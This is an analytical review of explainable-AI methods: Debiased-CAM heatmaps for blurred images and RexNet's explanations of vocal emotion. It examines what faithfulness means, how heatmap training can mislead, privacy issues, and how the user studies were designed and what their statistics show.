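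An explanation is usually called faithful if it matches what the model does, but the Debiased-CAM paper's title uses the word differently. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use the usual meaning in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* and contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. For heatmaps, the usual test is whether the highlighted evidence matters to the model's output. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) define faithfulness this way in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, their review of 57 papers on such methods.

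By this definition, the heatmap that marks the man could be faithful. Anglers often hold up their catch for a photo, so when the fish is too blurred to recognize, the man's pose may be the best remaining evidence for "Fish". Models sometimes rely on evidence that people overlook. *GLIMPSE* (2025) describes a model that correctly answered a question about a sports scene by using the surface and lines of the court, whereas people had looked at the players.

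Zhang and colleagues accept that the ordinary model's displaced heatmaps "truly reflect the model reasoning", but object that they conflict with what users expect and can damage users' trust. Their own measure, CAM Faithfulness, scores how closely a heatmap matches the one another network produced for the sharp version of the image, not how well it reflects the model's reasoning.

One argument brings the two meanings closer together. Among the assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identify behind existing tests of faithfulness is that a model that makes similar decisions on similar inputs must be reasoning similarly, so its explanations should be similar too. If a model answers "Fish" for both the sharp and the blurred photo but its heatmap moves from the fish to the man, that shift would then be evidence that the heatmap is unfaithful. But this works only if the two photos are similar inputs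 for the model, and heavy blur removes most of the detail, so the model may really have switched to other evidence.

The same difficulty affects the malaria study. Kanamugire and Djoumessi compared heatmaps for clean and corrupted images of the same cell and found that they drifted apart at noise levels plausible in a clinic, often while accuracy held up. They conclude that the explanations had become unreliable, and worry that a clinician could receive a correct diagnosis with a misleading heatmap. But the drift alone can't show that the explanations are unreliable, because the heatmap may accurately reflect a model that has started to use different parts of the image.

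### Does the new heatmap show what the new model uses?

Zhang and colleagues train a new network rather than retouching the old model's heatmap, and Grad-CAM computes the new heatmap from the new network's own activations and gradients. This network also predicts better on degraded images, so the training must have changed more than the heatmap. A Debiased-CAM could therefore also be faithful in the usual sense, as an accurate account of a model that now relies on the fish.

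But training a heatmap to look right can change the heatmap more than it changes the model. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* with small pictures of clothes on photographic backgrounds. They added shortcuts, such as a coloured square in the corner, that usually indicated the answer during training but not in the test. They compared two ways of teaching a network to use the clothes instead.

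Training the heatmap directly, by penalising heat outside the clothes or by matching it to their outline, raised the share of heat on the clothes by up to 14 percentage points on average. Accuracy without the shortcut rose by at most 1.6 points. Changing the training images, for example by removing everything except the clothes, raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the heatmaps less. In one case, combining the methods made the network more accurate and more reliant on the clothes, and its heatmaps marked the clothes better but showed less accurately what affected its output. Dembinsky and colleagues link their results to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less informative once people optimise for it.

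Debiased-CAM belongs to the first group, because it optimises the heatmap directly. The comparison isn't exact, because Dembinsky and colleagues used object outlines as targets, while Debiased-CAM uses heatmaps from a network that has learned the same task. Those may be easier for another network to match while actually relying on the areas they mark. The large gains from AR2 also suggest that heatmap training can change a network's behaviour substantially. Still, Dembinsky and colleagues' result means that a high CAM Faithfulness score can't by itself show that the network relies on what the heatmap marks.

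A Grad-CAM heatmap may not show exactly which parts of the image the model used, because Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, and in a deep network each cell of that layer draws on a wide area of the image. A highlighted cell over the fish could still contain information about the man.

One way to find out is a deletion test, which hides the marked regions, as Zhang and Lim did with RexNet. Kanamugire and Djoumessi ran one on their malaria models, hiding the 196 patches of each image from hottest to coolest and comparing the result with a random order. All four explanation methods they tried did better than random. Zhang and colleagues measured predictions, captions, estimates of degradation and the match between heatmaps, but did not include a deletion test. On the blurred fish photo, this test would show whether covering the fish hurts the new model's prediction more than covering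 the man.

Deletion tests have weaknesses too, since a photo with holes in it is unlike anything the model was trained on. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that faithfulness tests rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions, and calls their validity an open problem.

Testing the heatmaps on people would not show whether they are faithful either, because an explanation can help people make better decisions without being true of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflected the model's reasoning.

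### Copying a bad heatmap

The method also depends on the clean-image heatmaps being right. Zhang and colleagues state this assumption and say that human labellers should check it, since correcting heatmaps towards untruthful ones would be "futile". They propose an interface for people to quickly rate whether each clean heatmap is acceptable, which would take less work than drawing the right regions by hand.

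The assumption can easily fail, because a heatmap "can be faithful to a bad reason", as Eshghi and colleagues put it. Ducks usually appear on water, so a network may learn to recognise ducks partly by the water around them. Its heatmap for a sharp photo would mark the water, and a second network trained to copy that heatmap would learn to mark it in blurred photos too. CAM Faithfulness would be high, because it measures only how well the second network copies the first.

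A person who rates the heatmaps can catch this, but people will tend to approve heatmaps that match their own idea of the right evidence. Training on those ratings can then push the network's explanations towards that idea, regardless of what evidence the network uses.

Zhang and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this. Heatmaps can expose social bias, for example when a model labels a woman a nurse and the heatmap marks her face. The same training could make the model rely less on faces, which would be a real improvement. It could also produce a model that still relies on the face while its heatmap marks something harmless, such as a stethoscope. Zhang and colleagues call the second outcome a "dark pattern", a term for designs that deceive users. The two models might produce identical heatmaps, so an auditor would have to change the face in the photo and see whether the label changes.

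### Privacy and commercial use

Zhang and colleagues' most developed application is a camera that blurs its images for privacy. The owner of the original photos trains the first network on them and computes the heatmaps. The second network trains on blurred copies, along with the labels, blur levels and heatmaps, and never receives a sharp photo. It can then recognise what someone in a blurred image is doing and mark the relevant region.

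This arrangement protects the photos, but the heatmaps come from the private originals and carry some information about them. In 2021, Zhang, Lim and two other researchers published a study of how attackers can use explanations to reconstruct a model's private inputs. A heatmap that marks the position of one object reveals much less than a photo does, but a company that wanted to use the method would still need to work out how much it reveals.

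IPI Singapore's *Improving Explainable Artificial Intelligence For Degraded Images* (2025) advertises Debiased-CAM to industry at technology readiness level 5, roughly the middle of the nine-level scale, and suggests radiology and self-driving vehicles as uses. It says that training needs no additional data. That is true in the sense that nobody has to annotate heatmaps, but the method does need clean versions of the training images, which a hospital whose old scanner produces only poor scans may not have.

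None of the five simulation studies used medical scans or tested a driving system. The advertisement also claims that the heatmaps make it easier to meet regulatory standards for explainability. For a radiologist who wants to know whether the model based its diagnosis on the tumour, a heatmap has to be faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense as well as match the one for a clean scan.

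## Did these explanations help people judge voices and images?

Lim and his co-authors ran four studies, two on voices and two on images. In the smallest, 14 people talked through their reactions to RexNet's explanations. The other three were experiments with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do short tasks. Workers had to have completed at least 5,000 tasks, have an approval rate above 97%, and pass a short quiz.

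Two of the experiments used a "balls and bins" question, which asked participants to spread 100 points over the possible labels instead of picking one. Someone might give a voice 70 points for neutral, 20 for angry and 10 for surprised. If the voice is angry, a multiple-choice question would record only a mistake, while this one also records that the person thought angry was possible. Zhang and colleagues say simpler questions are prone to lucky guesses and miss second choices.

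The experiments compared many conditions, so some differences were bound to appear by chance. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the explanations had no effect. Researchers often accept p-values below .05, but Zhang and Lim set the threshold at .005 for voices, and Zhang and colleagues set it at .001 for images.

### How people used RexNet's explanations

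Zhang and Lim recruited 14 participants through a university mailing list and spoke to them over Zoom. Each participant heard an acted clip and named the emotion, then saw RexNet's answer with some combination of its explanations and could change their own answer. Each participant did this three times.

Before seeing any explanation, participants did much of what the perceptual framework describes. They listened for shrillness or a flat voice, and one participant imagined how a neutral version would sound. This supports the choice of cues and comparison voices. But participants also noticed whether the voice rose or fell at the end of the sentence. RexNet doesn't measure this, because its pitch-range cue records how much the pitch varies but not the direction.

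Participants had more trouble with the saliency bar. One thought it showed the tone going up and down, and others were puzzled when it highlighted the gaps between words. Many found the comparison voices intuitive, although one person wrongly concluded from them that a sad clip was neutral.

The cues sometimes contradicted what people heard. One participant disagreed that a happy and a surprised clip had similar speaking rates. Zhang and Lim suggest that people and the system differ in how finely they distinguish such qualities. RexNet's labels may also contribute to the mismatch, since they reflect averages across the dataset.

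### Which explanations led to better answers?

For the main voice experiment, Zhang and Lim recruited 175 people and excluded 14 who never played a clip. They split the remaining 161 among five versions of the interface, about 32 people each. Participants practised on eight clips, learning the correct answer after each, and then labelled 16 more without feedback.

The study hid RexNet's prediction throughout the 16 main trials because participants in a pilot study sometimes copied it instead of studying the explanation. Hiding it made the explanations matter more, but Zhang and Lim acknowledge that it also made the task less realistic, because a real user would normally see the prediction and decide whether to accept it.

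The main measure was how many of the 100 points people gave to the correct emotion. The table compares each version with the one that had no explanation.

| Explanation | Points for the correct emotion | Rated helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency bar | No reliable gain | Marginally higher (p = .0443) |
| Comparison voices | Marginal gain (p = .0160) | Higher |
| Comparison voices and cues | Gain (p = .0007) | Higher |
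| All three | No reliable gain | Higher |

People who got all three explanations rated them helpful, but they didn't label the voices reliably better than people who got none. Zhang and Lim think the saliency bar was too technical and the full set overloaded people. Nobody described using several explanations together, and one participant was unsure how to apply them.

Another possibility is that some people hardly looked at the explanations. One wrote, "I trust my own instincts", and another said that the voice was all anyone needed. Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026), in *Not All Explanations Are Sought*, argue that people seek out an explanation when they expect it to help them act, feel better or understand more. Someone who trusts their own ear may expect none of these. The paper doesn't test this argument with an experiment, but the timings here are consistent with it. People with all three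 explanations took 26.1 seconds per clip, against 21.0 with none, and the difference wasn't significant. Five extra seconds is enough to play one or two comparison clips, but not to study everything on the screen.

The benefit of the cues and the harm from the saliency bar are also less certain than they look. Zhang and Lim compare each version against giving no explanation, but report no direct test of comparison voices with cues against comparison voices alone, or of the full set against the set without the bar. One version can differ significantly from no explanation while another doesn't, even when the two versions don't reliably differ from each other.

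### Did the comparison voices explain the AI?

RexNet's synthetic voices were too poor to use, so the comparison voices in both studies were real recordings of the same actor. One participant complained that every recording was "slightly far away" from the clip, and Zhang and Lim expect good synthetic voices to be closer.

Participants could also use the recordings as a shortcut, choosing emotions from a menu, hearing the actor perform each one and looking for the closest match. One person described narrowing down the possible emotions and then listening to each. This is a sensible way to recognise an emotion, but it doesn't require knowing anything about RexNet. A menu of recordings without any AI might have produced much of the same gain.

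The cues could also reveal the answer. They describe how the emotion RexNet recognised typically differs from the one on the menu, and Zhang and Lim used only clips that RexNet had labelled correctly. If a voice is listed as similar to happy on all six cues, happy is a good guess. The experiment is therefore better evidence that voices and cues help people recognise emotions than that they help people understand the model.

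### Do people find the corrected heatmaps more accurate?

In the first image experiment, Zhang and colleagues had 32 people judge ten photos, including a dog, a church and a French horn. Participants first saw the sharp photo with its label and marked the important parts on a five-by-five grid. They then saw the photo with no blur, weak blur or strong blur, beside three heatmaps in random order. The heatmaps were the ordinary model's heatmap for the sharp photo (Unbiased-CAM), the same model's heatmap for the photo as shown (Biased-CAM), and the retrained model's heatmap for the photo as shown (Debiased-CAM).

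The researchers measured how closely each heatmap correlated with the squares that people had marked. On blurred photos, Debiased-CAM reached 69.4% to 79.0% of Unbiased-CAM's correlation, while Biased-CAM reached only 21.3% to 43.7%. People's ratings out of 10 followed the same order, averaging 7.83 for Unbiased-CAM, 6.00 to 7.21 for Debiased-CAM, and 3.05 to 4.98 for Biased-CAM. These differences were statistically significant (p < .001).

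Participants' comments show that they judged a heatmap by whether it covered the whole object, left out the background and followed the object's shape. One person preferred a Debiased-CAM to the Unbiased-CAM because it fitted a golf ball more neatly. These judgments measure whether a heatmap matches what people think is important, which can differ from what the model used.

A heatmap that closely matches the areas people select may still not be useful. Müller (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* and notes that automated scores, including scores for this similarity, usually don't correspond to how much heatmaps help people in practice.

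The choice of photos also widened the gap between the heatmaps. Zhang and colleagues picked photos whose Biased-CAMs were visibly wrong under strong blur, and whose Debiased-CAMs fell roughly between the other two. They reasoned that if the Biased-CAM looked fine, people would have no difference to notice. That makes sense for testing whether people can see the improvement, but the improvement would probably be smaller in a random set of blurred photos.

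### Did they help people recognise blurred photos?

The second image experiment had 155 participants and 1,085 trials. Each person saw seven of the ten photos, so that they couldn't work out the last few by elimination. For each photo, they saw one version of it, one heatmap and the system's label, then spread 100 points over the ten possible labels. They also rated the heatmap, then saw the sharp photo and rated the heatmap again.

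| | Weak blur, Biased-CAM | Weak blur, Debiased-CAM | Strong blur, Biased-CAM | Strong blur, Debiased-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 18.2% | 9.5% | About 20% for all heatmaps | About 20% for all heatmaps |
| Points for the correct label | 75.4 | 82.8 | About 69 for all heatmaps | About 69 for all heatmaps |
| Rated truthfulness (1 to 10) | 5.6 | 7.7 | 4.4 | 6.4 |
| Rated helpfulness (−3 to 3) | 0.15 | 1.56 | −0.49 | 0.60 |

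When the photo was slightly blurred, people using the Debiased-CAM made about half as many mistakes. When it was heavily blurred, they liked the Debiased-CAM better than the Biased-CAM but were no more accurate with it. When the photo was sharp, they were right 99.0% of the time, whichever heatmap they saw.

The evidence that labelling improved is weaker than the evidence that ratings did. If the nine combinations of blur and heatmap were equally common, each had about 120 trials, so the drop in the error rate from 18.2% to 9.5% was a drop from about 22 mistakes to 11. The p-values on the charts of labelling results are .0011 for correctness and .0015 for confidence, just above the .001 threshold that Zhang and colleagues set. The evidence for an overall effect of heatmap type was weaker still, with p-values of .0428 for correctness and .0484 for confidence.

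Zhang and colleagues also write that the effect of the heatmaps on labelling depended on the level of blur, but their test of this was not significant. The heatmaps may well help under weak blur and not under strong blur, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

The study also had no condition without a heatmap, so it is unclear whether the Debiased-CAM helped people or the Biased-CAM misled them while the Debiased-CAM had no effect. Some comments suggest that heatmaps helped. One participant said that the Unbiased-CAM "pointed to the steeple" and made it clear that the photo showed a church. Others said that they could easily identify a sharp photo without any heatmap.

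The label on the screen was always right, so anyone who simply accepted it got the right answer. Zhang and Lim had tried to prevent this kind of copying in the voice experiment. It may explain why people were right 79.9% of the time under strong blur, even though about half the people in a pilot study couldn't recognise the photos. Having only ten labels to choose from must also have helped. One participant wrote that "without the heatmap and the suggestion, I would have no guess", and accepted the suggested label, "French horn".

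People sometimes misjudged the heatmaps. One participant thought a misleading Biased-CAM heatmap made a blurry picture clearer, then saw the sharp photo and realised that the heatmap marked the wrong place. Another said a correct heatmap focused on the wrong thing, but changed their mind when they saw a dog in the sharp photo.

### How people read a heatmap

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people compare a heatmap with the one they would have drawn themselves. They start by assuming that the AI would label the picture as they would. If the heatmap looks more like what they would draw for another label, they shift towards that label. In mathematical form, this is Bayes' rule:

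$$P(c \mid e, x) = \frac{p(e \mid c, x)\,P(c \mid x)}{\sum_{c'} p(e \mid c', x)\,P(c' \mid x)}$$

Here $P(c \mid x)$ is the probability, in a person's judgment before seeing the heatmap, that the AI gave image $x$ the label $c$. The term $p(e \mid c, x)$ measures how well heatmap $e$ fits what the person would draw for that label, and it falls exponentially as the two become less alike. The sum is over all the labels under consideration.

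Suppose you are 70% sure that an AI labelled a photo "fish" rather than "dog", but its heatmap fits "dog" three times as well. Your confidence in "fish" should fall to (0.7 × 1) / (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3), or about 44%.

To test the theory, Yang and colleagues asked people which of two labels an image recogniser had given to each of 89 photos, 59 of which it had labelled wrongly. One group saw heatmaps, another saw only the photos, and other participants outlined the regions they considered important. The theory's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with people's answers. Part of this correlation comes from the answers people gave without heatmaps, which the formula uses as its starting point, but including the heatmaps improved the predictions significantly.

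Without heatmaps, people expected the recogniser to be right 73% of the time. Heatmaps helped most when the recogniser was wrong, raising people's accuracy at predicting its answer by about 14 percentage points. When it was right, heatmaps slightly reduced their accuracy, because the recogniser sometimes relies on strange features even when its answer is correct. For 33 of the 89 photos, the heatmap made people's predictions worse.

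### What happens when the AI is wrong?

Lim's two projects can't show whether explanations help people find a model's errors, because participants never saw a wrong prediction. For voices, Zhang and Lim used only correct predictions with coherent explanations, to study the interface rather than the effect of errors. For images, Zhang and colleagues always showed the correct label and its heatmap, even when the model might have misread the blurred photo, and said they were not investigating how people find a model's errors.

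But spotting errors is one of the main reasons to want an explanation. Müller found that heatmaps usually help people judge the AI only when its prediction is wrong. They help people judge the image less often, and usually only when the prediction is right. People in the second image experiment judged the image and were given only correct labels, the condition in which heatmaps are more likely to help with that kind of task.

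Studies cited by Müller found that heatmaps can also lead people to agree uncritically with incorrect predictions. Debiased-CAM could have this effect if it neatly outlines an object that the model has misidentified. Researchers would have to test it with wrong labels to find out.

### Why did saliency seem to help with images but not voices?

Yang, Folke and Shafto's theory suggests one reason, although they tested it only on images. Most people have a fairly clear idea of what a heatmap for "church" should look like, so a heatmap that marks a steeple-shaped area of a blurred photo is evidence for a church. But few people know which word should be highlighted when a voice is angry. The highlighting then fits every emotion about equally well, and by the theory's formula, that leaves the person's beliefs unchanged.

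A bar also works poorly for vocal emotion. A flat or loud voice may last the whole sentence, in which case no single word should be highlighted. Other signs of emotion occur at one moment, such as a questioning tone on the last word.

Some of the apparent difference may come from what each experiment used as a comparison. Zhang and Lim compared the saliency bar with no explanation, while Zhang and colleagues compared Debiased-CAM with heatmaps that were often visibly wrong. Debiased-CAM might not have done better than a blurred photo with no heatmap. Müller found that null results and harm were common across the 68 studies, and that results depended heavily on what researchers compared heatmaps with.

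### Who benefits?

Zhang and Lim suggest that their explanations might be more useful for technical tasks, such as diagnosing engine noise, because most people are already skilled at hearing emotions. But their participants got only 49.9% of the practice clips right without help, so they had plenty of room to improve. Participants also differed widely in skill. The researchers found no significant difference in how explanations affected skilled and unskilled listeners, but with about 32 people per group, they could easily have missed a moderate one.

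People's preferences vary with the decision being explained. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn and colleagues, 2025), 698 people in the United States ranked six kinds of written explanation for decisions such as a refused loan or a medical diagnosis. Overall, they preferred a full list of causes to any explanation that drew a contrast. For the refused loan, they favoured explanations of what would have got it approved or how the applicant differed from successful ones. For a delayed car journey, a comparison with the driver's usual trip ranked about as high as the full list. The survey measured only what people liked, and in the voice experiment people liked explanations that didn't improve their answers.

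Some people can't use these explanations. In *The Perceptual Gap*, Choudhury (2026) points out that blind people use image-recognition apps to find out what is in front of them, but they can't see a heatmap on a photo. The experiments on RexNet and Debiased-CAM began with hearing or image-recognition checks, so they provide little evidence about people with sensory disabilities. Choudhury found only ten papers on explainable AI for this group.

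Explanations in words are more flexible, since software can present them as text, speech or braille. A deaf person can't compare two voices but could read that one is louder and faster. "Shriller", though, may mean little to someone who has never heard a voice. Words can also be wrong in ways the user can't check. As Choudhury notes, a blind person may confirm some parts of an image description by touch, hearing or smell, but not the colour of an object.
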